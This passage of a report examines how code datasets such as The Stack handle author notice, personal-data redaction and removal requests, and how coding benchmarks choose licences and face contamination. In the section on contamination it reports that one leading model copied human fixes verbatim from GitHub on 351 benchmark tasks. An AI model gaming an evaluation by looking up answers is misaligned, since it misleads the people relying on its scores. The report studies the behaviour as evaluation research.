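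The Stack is closer to the first example in size, but many of its files name people directly. Under the GDPR, a collector with no need to identify people also doesn't have to acquire extra information just to comply, which supports a decision not to gather millions of commit addresses. A company that fine-tunes a model on 50 recent projects and keeps their commit histories is much closer to the second example, and would struggle to argue that sending a few hundred emails is disproportionate.

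A collector who qualifies for the exception must still publish the information, including the sources. An article in National Law Review criticises the EDPB for reading the exception so narrowly that it is of little use for commercial training, and for leaving a general website notice as the mandatory measure. The first complaint seems overstated, since the EDPB's example excuses an AI developer. The second is fair, because a privacy page on a collector's website has the same weakness as a lookup tool.

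Each company that downloads a dataset and trains on it is responsible for its own use. If every such company emailed everyone named in The Stack, the notices would be spam. The EDPB recommends that these companies also tell people how to contact the original collector, which is more practical.

Under the GDPR, people can object when a company uses their personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right belongs to the person the data is about, whoever owns the repository. A contributor could therefore object to the use of their own name and email address, even though BigCode's opt-out accepts requests only from repository owners. BigCode gives a separate email address for concerns about personal data. Since developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, the EDPB suggests letting people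 object before collection starts.

### Removing personal details

BigCode tried to reduce the problem by redacting personal data. To train its detector, StarPII, the team paid 1,399 crowd-workers to mark names, addresses and secrets in 12,000 code samples. The tool replaces what it finds with placeholders. *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on the model BigCode trained on the redacted data, reports the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of real cases it found) on test files.

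| Type of data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 98% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 90% | 94% |
| Names | 86% | 97% |
| Passwords | 71% | 96% |
| Access keys | 62% | 81% |
| Usernames | 52% | 75% |

For keys, this was a clear improvement on BigCode's earlier pattern search, which found only slightly more than half of them, according to *SantaCoder* (2023). But StarPII still missed about one key in five, and the test included only 118 keys. BigCode stopped trying to redact usernames in code because the detector confused them with other text. To avoid false alarms, BigCode also ignored single-word names and very short keys, so the final redaction misses somewhat more than the table shows. False alarms may also be more common in ordinary code, because the team chose more than half of the samples for being likely to contain secrets.

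Redaction can also conflict with attribution. The annotators marked names in licence headers separately, since authors usually put them there on purpose. But the detector couldn't reliably tell these names from others, and BigCode merged the categories. StarPII can therefore delete the author's name from the copyright line that the MIT License requires people to keep.

Hugging Face used the same detector on the training set of version 3 and warns that sensitive information may remain. The dataset also lists each repository under its owner's account name, which is often the owner's real name. Users need that field to trace the code, so the dataset keeps some personal data by design. Hugging Face did not redact the contents of the full collection, which may contain emails, credentials and keys that were public on GitHub, and makes users responsible for removing them.

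*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports that its newer detector had higher recall than rival tools in 11 of 14 comparisons, but the paper set the false-alarm rate on chat conversations, so the results may not carry over to code.

An owner would plainly want to be told, for example, about a leaked key. Redaction hides the key from people who use the dataset, but the key remains on GitHub and may still work until the owner cancels it.

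### What research ethics asks

Universities have committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, that approve research on people. Under US rules, someone is a human subject if researchers interact with them or use identifiable private information about them. Boards therefore commonly treat public code as outside their remit, which is why Xu and Quispe had no formal IRB review.

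This leads to an odd difference in how some projects handle surveys and collected code. *RiskHarvester* (2025), which presents a tool that ranks leaked secrets by risk, obtained IRB approval for a survey of developers and gave the participants a consent form. Its dataset of secrets from real software, which is arguably more sensitive than the survey, is protected by restricted access under a data protection agreement.

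*Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007) recounts El-Emam's 2001 argument that researchers need informed consent from open-source developers because the developers didn't intend their work as a subject of research. The paper adds that removing names may not protect developers, because anyone can search for a published piece of code and find out who wrote it.

*Should I Get Involved?* (2022) calls such developers "indirect participants" and imagines a study that links security flaws in open-source projects to gaps in their contributors' training. Naming the projects would let readers identify the contributors, but if the researchers publish only totals, reviewers may object that nobody can reproduce the work. A benchmark of real bugs has the same problem because it needs the faulty code, which may be traceable to the person who wrote it. A review board that asks only whether the code is public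 will miss this kind of harm.

### What could replace individual notice

The easiest substitute for notifying each author is an announcement before collection. A collector could publish its selection rules, the planned date and a way to object, then wait two months. BigCode released its dataset before opening the opt-out, and reversing that order would have taken little extra work. Many authors would still miss the announcement, but those who saw it could object before anyone had downloaded the dataset.

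For smaller collections, a notice inside each project is better. For *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* (2023), researchers checked each repository for a notice about their study before gathering data. If there was none, they added one through a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can discuss and accept or refuse. The study followed a scandal in which University of Minnesota researchers tried to slip malicious code into the Linux kernel and the kernel project banned the whole university. A pull request needs no email addresses, and contributors can see it where they already work. This method suits dozens of projects but would be a nuisance at the scale of The Stack.

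Repository owners can signal their wishes to collectors, for example with a file stating whether they allow training, but they won't learn from this whether anyone is collecting their code.

The forges are best placed to notify authors on a large scale. GitHub can reach account holders through the site even when the email addresses in their commits are out of date, and it gave Copilot users 30 days' notice of its own training plans. It could show owners which public datasets include their repositories, using the repository names that careful dataset publishers already record. This wouldn't reach people without accounts, and GitHub has no obvious duty to do it for other organisations' datasets.

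A collector who can't notify every author could contact a random sample, with the forge's permission. A thousand messages wouldn't inform the other authors, but the replies would show how many authors object, which the existing surveys can't.

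## What removal requests achieve

Authors who learn that a dataset contains their code can often ask its makers to remove it, and many collectors offer them no other recourse. The best evidence on whether these requests work comes from The Stack, because it has had a removal process since November 2022 and BigCode has published several of the cut-off dates.

### The case for opt-out as a compromise

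Supporters of opt-out, such as the person replying for Hugging Face in *Opt-out form*, contrast it with scraping in secret. They argue that an opt-out keeps the collection "big enough to train really good models" while still letting the people who object most have their code removed.

Removal requests have so far barely reduced the size of the dataset. Before training its StarCoder2 models on version 2 of The Stack, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. That took out 22,066 source files, while the training set had roughly 654 million. No model would be noticeably worse without those files, so a collector has little to gain by refusing such requests.

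An opt-out also gives the collector a reason to publish what the dataset contains, since authors otherwise wouldn't know what to ask to have removed. Anyone can check whether The Stack includes their projects, but authors can't check a company's private training set and so can't usefully object to it.

This argument is good for permissively licensed code, because a collector who follows the licence already has permission, and removal gives authors more than they could demand. It is much weaker for the unlicensed code in versions 2 and 3. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe the opt-out as version 2's way of addressing licensing concerns, but for unlicensed code it is a substitute for permission that BigCode never had.

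### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer has twelve projects on GitHub and wants them out of The Stack.

A developer who wants her code removed begins with BigCode's lookup page, *Am I in The Stack?*, where she types her GitHub username and picks a version of the dataset. The page searches a list of owners and repositories and shows the matches. For version 2, it links each match to the copy in the Software Heritage archive, which supplied the files, so she may find projects she deleted from GitHub years ago.

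The search covers only repositories under the developer's own name. If none of them are in the dataset, the search returns "No, your code is not in The Stack", even if other people have copied her code into projects that are included.

If there are matches, the page gives her a link that opens a request on GitHub with her repositories filled in. She can delete some from the list or replace the whole list with "all". The form also covers commits, GitHub issues and posts on Stack Overflow. According to Hughes and colleagues, sending the request takes two clicks for someone who is logged in.

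In 2022, BigCode asked developers who wanted their code removed to fill in a form with their username and email address, wait for an invitation to a private repository, and open an issue there. They had to withdraw all their public repositories or none. BigCode made the process simpler and faster in March 2023, but requests now go into a public repository, where anyone can read who asked and which projects they named. This is awkward for someone who wants a project removed because it contains personal data. BigCode does give an email address for people who have difficulty with the process.

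After receiving a removal request, BigCode verifies ownership of the repositories by automatically checking that the account that sent the request matches the owner's name. This shows that the requester controls the repositories, but not that they wrote what is in them. Someone who has deleted or renamed their account can't pass the check.

BigCode stores each removal request with pointers to the code, so that it can keep that code out of future versions of its dataset. A developer who starts a new project the following year may have to ask again.

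A removal request does not immediately remove code from The Stack. On BigCode's *Datasets* page, the team promises to exclude the repositories from "the next iteration of The Stack", so the developer who made the request has to wait for a new release.

A new release doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded. BigCode tried to deal with this in The Stack's terms of use, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces as *HuggingFace The Stack TOS 2023-07*. Anyone who downloads the dataset agrees to update their copy to the latest usable version, which the maintainers name in a discussion thread. The maintainers promise to email users when that version changes. Anyone who shares the dataset has to include the terms and require recipients to agree to them. ScanCode classes the terms as limited copyleft, although the dataset itself excludes copyleft code.

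The rule is sensible, but it depends on goodwill. Users don't have to confirm that they have updated, and the terms don't mention models they have already trained. The duty also begins only when the maintainers name a newer version, so if the maintainers stop releasing updates, users don't have to do anything.

### Three months or three years

BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months but warned that the schedule might change with the volume of requests. The table shows what happened to version 1, using the cut-off dates in the changelog kept by Hugging Face.

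| Release | Requests applied | Time since the previous cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 | Up to 15 November 2022 | First round |
| Version 1.2 | Up to 9 February 2023 | 86 days |
| Version 1.3 | Before 29 July 2026 | Nearly three and a half years |

For the first round, *SantaCoder* gives a different cut-off date, 31 October, and reports only nine removal requests, covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already left out 161 of these repositories because they had no permissive licence, and it removed the other 138.

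BigCode kept to its update schedule only once. A developer who sent a removal request on 10 February 2023, one day too late for version 1.2, waited until the summer of 2026. At the planned pace, BigCode would have released thirteen updates in that time.

The team still handled requests for version 2. It added the new repositories to the lookup page, announced the coming training run on X, and gave developers until 20 November 2023 to object. StarCoder2 was trained on version 2.0.1, and the team later removed more code in version 2.1. But people who downloaded version 1 during those years still received the code of everyone who had objected since February 2023.

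The near-deduplicated edition of version 1 of The Stack, which BigCode recommends for training, was still at version 1.2 on 25 July 2026. That day, Hugging Face showed 20,100 downloads for the previous month.

BigCode had also planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict its use, including for training new models, if it could no longer maintain it. During the gap it neither updated version 1 nor withdrew it, and the terms on the download page in July 2026 were the same as in 2023. The team was working on version 2 and had not abandoned The Stack, but that didn't help anyone whose code was in version 1.

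Other researchers have written as if BigCode had carried out the plan. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, describes StarCoderData, a cleaned dataset made from version 1.2 with removal requests applied up to 9 February 2023. It then states that The Stack is "regularly updated to process validated data removal requests". When the report came out in March 2026, version 1 had gone three years without an update. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey of the field, says that version 2 receives periodic updates that respect developers' requests. A reader of either would reasonably conclude that someone was processing removal requests.

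Version 1.3 also dropped the repositories of users and organisations that are no longer on GitHub. This helps people who closed their accounts and so couldn't pass the ownership check.

Hugging Face applied existing removal requests before releasing version 3 of the collection. It promises to remove further repositories before each patch release, but sets no schedule for patches. Its documentation doesn't require downloaders to update. The collection's licence allows any use that credits the source, though users must also follow the licences on the code itself. Under these terms, someone who downloaded version 3.0 in July can keep training on it after a patch comes out.

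### How many people have asked

Few people asked at first: 44 in time for StarCoder, and 91 users and organisations in the round for StarCoder2.

The total is now much larger. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, an index of GitHub activity, counted 1,664 issues in BigCode's current opt-out repository in February 2026, and a participant in *Opt-out form* puts the number above 1,700. One person can file several issues, so these figures don't show how many people made requests. Still, most of the requests must have come after the StarCoder2 cut-off, when many developers first heard of version 2. One of them, Ian (2024), wrote on a mailing list about Guix, a free-software package manager, that he wanted his code out of the models "in order to keep it free".

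Ecosyste.ms doesn't separate open requests from closed ones. It gives an average closing time of about two months, but that average covers all of BigCode's repositories, including ordinary bug reports, and excludes requests that are still open.

Several objectors have complained that almost all the requests remain open, and one of them, a developer called scy who found 91 of their own repositories in version 2, concluded that BigCode was ignoring them. An open request doesn't necessarily mean that, because the maintainers can drop a repository from the next release without closing the issue.

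Someone who requests removal cannot tell from an open issue with no reply whether their code has been removed. They have to check the lookup page for each new version. BigCode could spare them this with an automatic message naming the first release without their code.

### The complaint about StarCoder2

*Legal issue(s)* records the best-documented dispute over a removal request. The developer arborelia had asked Hugging Face not to use their code, and the lookup page listed it as removed from version 2.1 of the dataset. But Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained the code and had been used to train StarCoder2. Arborelia posted the complaint on the pages for the dataset and the model, and demanded that Hugging Face stop distributing both.

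The maintainers have not answered in either thread. The only reply on the dataset's page seems to come from another user, who had looked through the repository, found it small, and guessed that it would disappear "pretty soon". This user was training models on the dataset and offered to leave arborelia's code out. The offer was probably the quickest result anyone got from a complaint about The Stack, but it did not bind anyone else using the dataset.

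Part of the complaint goes beyond the terms, which require downloaders to update their copy of the data but not to retrain a model. StarCoder2 also appears to have been trained before version 2.1 was released, since an early copy of the lookup page lists it as trained on version 2.0.1 and doesn't include version 2.1.

The objection to the continued distribution of version 2.0.1 is much stronger, because BigCode left it open to everyone and so made it easy for new users to train on code that BigCode had already agreed to remove. Other researchers may need the old version to reproduce StarCoder2's results, but BigCode could have given it only to researchers who asked for it.

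### Copies, forks and shared repositories

A request removes a repository but not the copies of its code in other people's projects, a weakness that *StarCoder* admits.

Suppose the developer with twelve projects has written a small date library under the MIT License, and thirty other projects contain a copy. Her request removes her repository but not those thirty projects, because their owners haven't asked for removal and the licence allows them to keep the library.

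Deduplication makes the effect of a removal request hard to predict when other projects have copied the code. If the publisher removes a developer's repository before deduplication, her library stays in the training set as a copy under another project's name. If the publisher removes the repository afterwards, when only one file from each group of similar files remains, the library may disappear completely.

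Version 2 of the dataset often lists a copied file under a different project from the one where it first appeared, so the file sometimes isn't listed under its original owner's name. A filter that looks for the original owner's repositories would miss those files.

Hugging Face could handle removal requests better in version 3. According to the documentation, the full collection lists every repository that contains each distinct file and numbers the groups of near-duplicates, so an ordinary database query could find the copies of a developer's files. The difficulty is deciding which copies to delete. The developer's repositories probably also contain files by other people, such as a popular library or the text of a licence, and if Hugging Face removed every copy of those, her request would delete other people's work. Hugging Face would first have to establish who wrote each file.

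A removal request from a repository's owner doesn't cover its forks, because each fork belongs to the person who made it. Version 3 includes only forks with at least five stars, which excludes most of them, and records which repository each one came from. Hugging Face could reasonably drop the forks of any repository whose owner has opted out, at least where the fork adds little of its own.

Re-uploads are a different problem, because they copy the dataset itself. The terms for version 1 require anyone who shares it to pass on the duty to update, but version 3's documentation has no such requirement. Somebody has put data from version 3 on another Hugging Face page, with the original documentation and its promise of patch releases. A patch to the official dataset won't change that page. An author would have to find each re-upload and write to the person who posted it.

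Contributors to other people's projects can do the least to get their code removed, as the NixOS contributor found. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, another participant offered to put the request on the agenda of the project's Steering Committee. The committee's decision would apply to all members, whether they object to models training on their code or want them to.

BigCode's removal procedure checks ownership, although the dataset card for version 1 asks for "proof of code contribution", which suggests that contributors could apply for themselves. The form also covers GitHub issues, so a contributor may be able to withdraw their own bug reports while their code stays in the dataset.

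### Models that have already trained

Removing code from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. BigCode trained its own models on earlier versions of The Stack, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and JetBrains among the companies that did the same. Hughes and colleagues call the removal of specific information from a trained model "an open technical challenge".

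Research on machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The only sure method is to retrain the model without those data. Training StarCoderBase, the main model of BigCode's 2023 release, took 320,256 processor-hours, or about 26 days on a cluster of 512 processors. Nobody will repeat that for one request, but a developer can honour all the requests received so far when training the next model.

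Developers can also prepare for deletion by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate component on each, so that they later have to retrain only the component that used the deleted code. This tends to make the model worse, and it has to be set up before training. SILO's separate store avoids the need to retrain, but only for the material kept there.

Some methods adjust a finished model so that it stops producing chosen passages, which is cheaper than retraining it. They may be good enough to suppress a leaked password or a long, distinctive function. Showing that nothing remains is much harder, because a differently worded prompt may still produce the passage. What the model learned about programming in general from one file is also mixed with what it learned from millions of others. If the developer has released the model for download, people who have the old version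 can keep using it.

An output filter is therefore more practical than unlearning for an author who mainly fears that a model will repeat their code, although such filters miss altered copies. A filter does nothing for an author who never wanted to contribute to the model.

A removal request can therefore mostly affect future models. The NixOS contributor accepted this but still thought a request was worthwhile, since it has no downside and might keep the code out of the next model. This is reasonable, provided the next developer uses a current version of the dataset.

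### Other ways to get code removed

A copyright owner can send a takedown notice to the site that hosts the data. Under the DMCA, a US host is protected against damages for hosting material its users uploaded if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. This gives the host a reason to act that an informal request doesn't. The sender doesn't need a GitHub account or a new release of the dataset, and can also send a notice about a re-uploaded copy.

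People send takedown notices over such material. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices*, a public log, had folders for 2022, 2023 and 2024, with entries connected to The New York Times, Stability AI and the developer of so-vits-svc, an open-source program that converts singing voices. The senders therefore include at least one programmer as well as large companies. In mid-2024 the log's index was under one kilobyte, so it can have listed only a handful of notices. An entry proves only that someone complained.

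A takedown notice works best for code without a licence. The developer valknight skipped the opt-out form and filed a legal complaint about an unlicensed project. An author who used the MIT License would have to argue that the publisher broke the licence's conditions, for example by leaving out the copyright notice. Hugging Face publishes version 3 of the dataset as well as hosting it. The DMCA protects hosts from liability for material that users upload, so it probably wouldn't cover the company's own collection.

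For version 2, Software Heritage was an important place to send removal requests, because users had to download the files from there. If the archive had deleted a file, later users couldn't have downloaded it from there, whatever BigCode did. But an archive exists to keep code that its owners might delete. Software Heritage wants model developers to offer an opt-out, which is much less than agreeing to erase files itself. Deleting a file from the archive also has no effect on version 3, because that version includes the code.

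Benchmarks are easier to change because they are small. Deleting one of the 43 repositories in Long Code Arena's documentation test would take a few minutes. But models tested before and after the deletion would have been given different sets of problems, so their scores would no longer be strictly comparable. Maintainers therefore have a reason to keep the old version available, as happened with The Stack 2.0.1.

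A collector can also publish the objections it receives. Common Crawl (2025), whose web archive many AI developers use, published its full list of legal opt-out requests because many downstream users didn't know about them. It has since marked the announcement as obsolete. The requests sent to BigCode are already public, so anyone with an old copy of The Stack could remove the named repositories without waiting for a new release.

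Platforms can collect far more objections than a form can. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (March 2023) reported on a similar system for pictures. Owners had withdrawn just over 40,000 artworks one at a time through a lookup site, while more than 79 million came through partnerships with platforms and large rightholders such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. The partnership total is weak evidence of what each artist wanted, because a company may have decided for thousands of them. But the ratio of roughly two thousand to one suggests that a setting on GitHub would collect many more objections than BigCode's form.

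GitHub doesn't seem close to offering an opt-out file for repositories. Le Meur (2026), who directs a digital publishing laboratory, wrote in March that he and others had discussed one with GitHub, but they hadn't agreed on how to do it. He added that AI companies don't follow new kinds of opt-out signal anyway.

The only way for authors to keep code out of a dataset without anyone else's cooperation is to make the repository private before the next crawl. When BigCode collected version 1 of The Stack, it could reach only 137 million of the 221 million repositories on its list. However, making a repository private also hides it from its intended users, and an archive may already have a copy.

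### Technical delay and staffing

Some of the delay in acting on removal requests has a good technical reason. Rebuilding and uploading terabytes of data for every request would be wasteful, and researchers couldn't compare results if the dataset changed each day. The publisher also has to update whatever it has made from the dataset, such as the near-deduplicated edition and the redacted training files. Handling requests in batches every three months is a reasonable compromise.

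BigCode took 16 days to release version 1.1 after its cut-off for removal requests, and 39 days to release version 1.2. At that pace, even a developer who had just missed a cut-off should have waited between four and five months. Processing time can't explain the remaining three years of the gap in version 1.

The number of requests doesn't explain it either. The opt-out repository received an average of fewer than two a day between March 2023 and February 2026, and software could verify the owners.

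Staffing and priorities are a better explanation. ServiceNow and Hugging Face together gave BigCode the equivalent of six full-time employees during its first phase, and volunteers contributed at least as much time. Those people were building datasets and models, and maintaining an old dataset brings researchers little credit once a newer one exists. Version 3 came from Hugging Face's own code research team instead of BigCode. The cut-off for version 1.3 fell in the same month as the release of version 3, which suggests the old requests were processed when somebody was working on The Stack again.

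More staff wouldn't solve the harder problems of copies under other owners and models that have already been trained, but a small team can still handle removal requests. It could publish the verified list as a plain file every month, ask everyone with a copy of the dataset to apply it, and rebuild the data when it has time.

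## Why evaluation datasets choose licences differently

Benchmarks are so small that removing one project can change every score, while removing one from a training set makes almost no difference to its users. A benchmark also loses value once models have trained on its answers. This gives its makers a reason to care about licences, one that the builders of The Stack didn't have.

Most current coding benchmarks are modelled on SWE-bench, released in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and more than a third of the tasks (850) come from Django, a web framework. Each task gives an AI model a bug report and the project as it stood before the fix, and the benchmark then runs the project's tests on the model's repair. The published task includes the report, the tests, the human repair, the project's name and the pull request number, so anyone can look up on GitHub who fixed the bug.

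### Permissive code that anyone can pass on

SWE-bench required each project's licence to allow free use of the software, but not to be permissive. For example, 57 of its tasks come from Pylint, a GPL-licensed tool that checks Python code for mistakes.

Some later teams were stricter. Bogomolov and colleagues accepted only four permissive licences for Long Code Arena. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) also required permissive licences. Its team at Nebius, a cloud computing company, wrote software that automatically turned pull requests into 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python repositories. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) kept the rule and extended the collection to 20 programming languages, with 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories.

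Permissive licences make it easier to republish the code. For each of the 32,079 tasks, the team supplies a Docker image, a packaged copy of the project with the software needed to run it. The images total 26 tebibytes. Publishing them means distributing whole projects, so the team needs permission from the projects' authors, which a permissive licence gives with few conditions. The GPL would also allow this, but it places more duties on everyone who passes the images on.

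In their impact statement, Badertdinov and colleagues present the licence rule and automatic scans for leaked passwords and keys as ways to ensure responsible collection and redistribution. The statement doesn't mention asking code authors for permission or removing tasks at their request.

SWE-rebench V2 is also meant for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded when the tests pass, so any benchmark with automatic tests can also be used for training. A developer who wouldn't mind a project being used to test models may still object to its use in training them.

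### Copyleft code that models may not have seen

By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, uses open-source projects only if they are under the GPL or a similar copyleft licence. Its team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, reasoned that permissively licensed projects are especially likely to be used as training data, while copyleft creates "legal barriers" to using code in commercial models. The team also bought private code from startups.

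| Part | Projects | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | 731 | Copyleft projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 12 | 858 | Copyleft projects | Private |
| Commercial | 18 | 276 | Startups' private code | Private, with published results |

Scale AI contacted the startups and signed formal agreements with them. For the copyleft projects, it relied on the licence.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a much larger collection, *The Heap*, which contains 32.7 million distinct files in 57 programming languages from 733,663 GitHub repositories. It has no set tasks. Researchers use the files to study how models handle code they haven't seen, for example by asking a model to complete a file. The Heap's licence list is broader than Scale AI's and includes weak copyleft licences such as Mozilla's.

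Katzy and colleagues argue that training on copyleft code is unattractive because it might oblige users of the model to publish their own programs. They hope this risk will deter developers from training on The Heap, which they release for research only. That restriction may be hard to enforce, because the GPL forbids anyone who passes on the code from adding restrictions, so a company that takes a GPL file from The Heap still has all the rights the GPL gives it.

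Repository owners can opt out of The Heap. Katzy and colleagues concede that this is "not ideal" because it leaves the work to authors, many of whom published their code before anyone trained models on it.

Choosing copyleft code also means using the work of people who may be especially opposed to AI. BigCode left GPL code out of The Stack partly because copyleft supporters had protested. Testing a model on a program is a much smaller imposition than training on it, and the GPL allows people to run and redistribute the program. But a benchmark maker who chooses code because its licence discourages training has good reason to ask its authors what they think.

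### Whether copyleft keeps code out of training

The copyleft strategy works only if model developers avoid training on copyleft code. Those who filter their training data by licence, such as the Apertus and Comma teams, try to avoid it, but some still ends up in their data when someone copies a GPL file into an MIT project.

Katzy and colleagues consider the licence but also compare each file with five public training datasets, including the first two versions of The Stack. They remove comments and spacing before comparing, so they can still detect a copy if its licence notice was deleted. They label the matches instead of deleting them, so a researcher testing StarCoder2 can exclude only the files that also appear in The Stack v2. The sample entry in their paper, a GPL file from a small operating system written in Lisp, is labelled as having an exact copy in The Stack v2.

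The Heap leaves The Pile and CodeClippy out of its comparison because errors in their data made it hard to tell which language each file was in. Its labels therefore can't rule out contamination for a model trained on The Pile, which had the highest share of matches with copyleft repositories in the team's earlier study.

Copyleft gives much weaker protection against developers who use all public code, because fair use does not depend on the author's choice of licence, and neither do the rights that GitHub's terms give GitHub and Microsoft. The developers known to filter by licence mostly build open models, while the companies behind the leading proprietary models disclose little about their data. Deng and colleagues expected copyleft to keep code out of proprietary models in particular, but this is least certain for the leading ones, which people most want to compare.

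Some of the projects also changed licence. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro includes Teleport, which controls access to servers, and Element's web chat program. Both used the Apache licence until Teleport switched to copyleft in late 2023 and Element's program switched in 2024. Code they published before then is still available under the Apache licence, so a dataset builder who accepted only permissive code in 2022 could have included both projects.

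A licence also doesn't stop a model from looking up the answer during a test. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model copied the human fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Their new version cuts off internet access while the model works, but they note that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models, which may have memorised them in training.

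### What the contamination studies measure

No study appears to have directly compared contamination in copyleft and permissively licensed tasks. The available measurements mostly cover SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, where most projects have permissive licences.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by hand. They revealed each bug report piece by piece without showing the model any code, and experts looked for details in its answers that it could only have known already. Each model showed clear signs of such knowledge on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%.

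*BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) found that over 85% of the repositories behind six bug-fixing benchmarks were in The Stack v2, the kind of exposure the copyleft strategy is meant to avoid. It also introduced a way to detect contaminated tasks from a model's answers and the project's history. Removing those tasks lowered most models' success rates on medium-difficulty problems by more than a fifth. The drop shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, which suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the answer.

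SWE-Bench Pro comes closest to a licence comparison, since some models attempted both its public copyleft tasks and its private tasks from startups.

| Model | Public copyleft tasks solved | Private commercial tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |

The private tasks may be harder, as Deng and colleagues suggest, but the models may also have seen the public projects in training. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it includes no tasks from permissively licensed projects. A proper test would match copyleft and permissive projects by age, popularity and difficulty. The held-out part of SWE-Bench Pro can't settle the question either. Its tasks are secret, but they come from open-source projects whose code a model may have trained on.

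### Who licensed the bug report?

Most of these benchmarks republish text as well as code, and the licence in a repository may not cover the text. The MIT licence applies to "this software and associated documentation files", which does not obviously include a bug report written by someone outside the project.

Kandpal and colleagues read the clause in GitHub's terms that puts additions to a repository under the repository's licence as also covering issues and comments. If they are right, the terms fill some of the gap. Their reading is plausible because each issue tracker belongs to a repository. But the clause is headed "Contributions Under Repository License", and someone reporting a crash may not think of the report as a contribution, so a court could read the clause either way.

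The case is stronger for commit messages because Git stores them with the code, everyone who copies the full repository gets them, and they usually come from the person who submitted the change. Pull request reviews are more mixed. Replacement code suggested by a reviewer looks like a contribution to the project, but an argument about whether a feature is worth having looks much less like one.

The GitHub clause doesn't cover text posted elsewhere. Django takes bug reports on its own website, so GitHub's terms didn't license the reports behind SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks. The benchmark's makers need some other permission for that text, or an exception such as fair use. Many reports are too short or factual for copyright to protect much of them, but it protects a long explanation of a bug as it would any other writing.

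Scale AI rewrote its task descriptions, using information from issues, pull requests and commits. This lowers the risk, because nobody owns the fact that a program fails on a certain input. A close paraphrase could still count as an adaptation, and would then have to carry the GPL if the original did.

SWE-rebench V2 publishes the original text. In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, *SWE rebench V2*, each task has separate fields for the bug report and the pull request description, but only one for the licence. A user could easily assume that the licence covers the whole task, but it may apply only to the code. Separate licence labels for code and text would be more accurate, with "unclear" allowed for the text.

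### When an owner withdraws a project

Scale AI took at most 100 tasks from any one project. Suppose a project supplies 80 of the 731 public tasks and its owner asks for them to be withdrawn. A model that had solved 320 of the 731 tasks would have scored 43.8%. On the remaining 651, its score would be 46.1% if it had solved 20 of the withdrawn tasks, or 39.9% if it had solved 60. Its rank against another model scored on the old set may therefore change, even though the model itself hasn't.

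When tasks are withdrawn from a benchmark, old scores are fairly easy to correct if the maintainers have published every model's result on every task, because anyone can recalculate the scores without the withdrawn tasks. Dan and colleagues recommend numbering each version of a benchmark and releasing all the grades, because new defects are found as models improve. The same records would help with removal requests, since a company that published only its total score would have to run the test again.

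Maintainers already make much larger changes to correct mistakes. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of the 731 public tasks and repaired 391. In one task, models had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions included no requirement to drop the ending from "Sample.app". No model configuration had solved the task before the team added that detail. All five systems tried afterwards solved it.

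Repairing a task disrupts comparisons more than deleting it, because models have to attempt it again under the new instructions. In the original 2025 paper, the best model solved 43.6% of the public tasks, and in 2026 Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the corrected set. Some of that rise comes from better models and some from better tasks, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure progress. If maintainers accept this disruption for the sake of accuracy, comparability is a poor reason to refuse an author's request.

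Benchmark maintainers have a reason to keep old versions, since other researchers may want to check published results. SWE-bench copied each repository, with its full history, to its own GitHub account so that later changes by the owners couldn't break the tasks. This is sensible for research, but it means that a project stays in the benchmark even if its owner deletes the original. Other people make copies too. For example, somebody has put SWE-rebench on another Hugging Face page, *mirror SWE rebench*, where the original maintainers can't delete tasks.

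### Dated releases, pointers and new tasks

Regular releases make it less disruptive to remove a project. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) describes 860 Python tasks arranged by month, with new ones added continuously. A benchmark maintainer could leave withdrawn projects out of each new month without affecting earlier results. For earlier months, they could delete the code and bug reports but keep the task numbers and grades. The old scores could still be recalculated from those grades, although nobody could rerun the withdrawn tasks from the official copy.

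Dated tasks also protect against contamination without relying on copyleft. Badertdinov and colleagues compare the date of each bug report with each model's release date and flag results where the model could have seen the answer. A model may have trained on a project's older code, but it is unlikely to have trained on the fix for a bug reported after its release. In their 2025 test, DeepSeek-V3's March version solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of tasks from March and April. An earlier version did slightly better on the recent tasks and worse on SWE-bench Verified. The team took this as a possible sign of contamination, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

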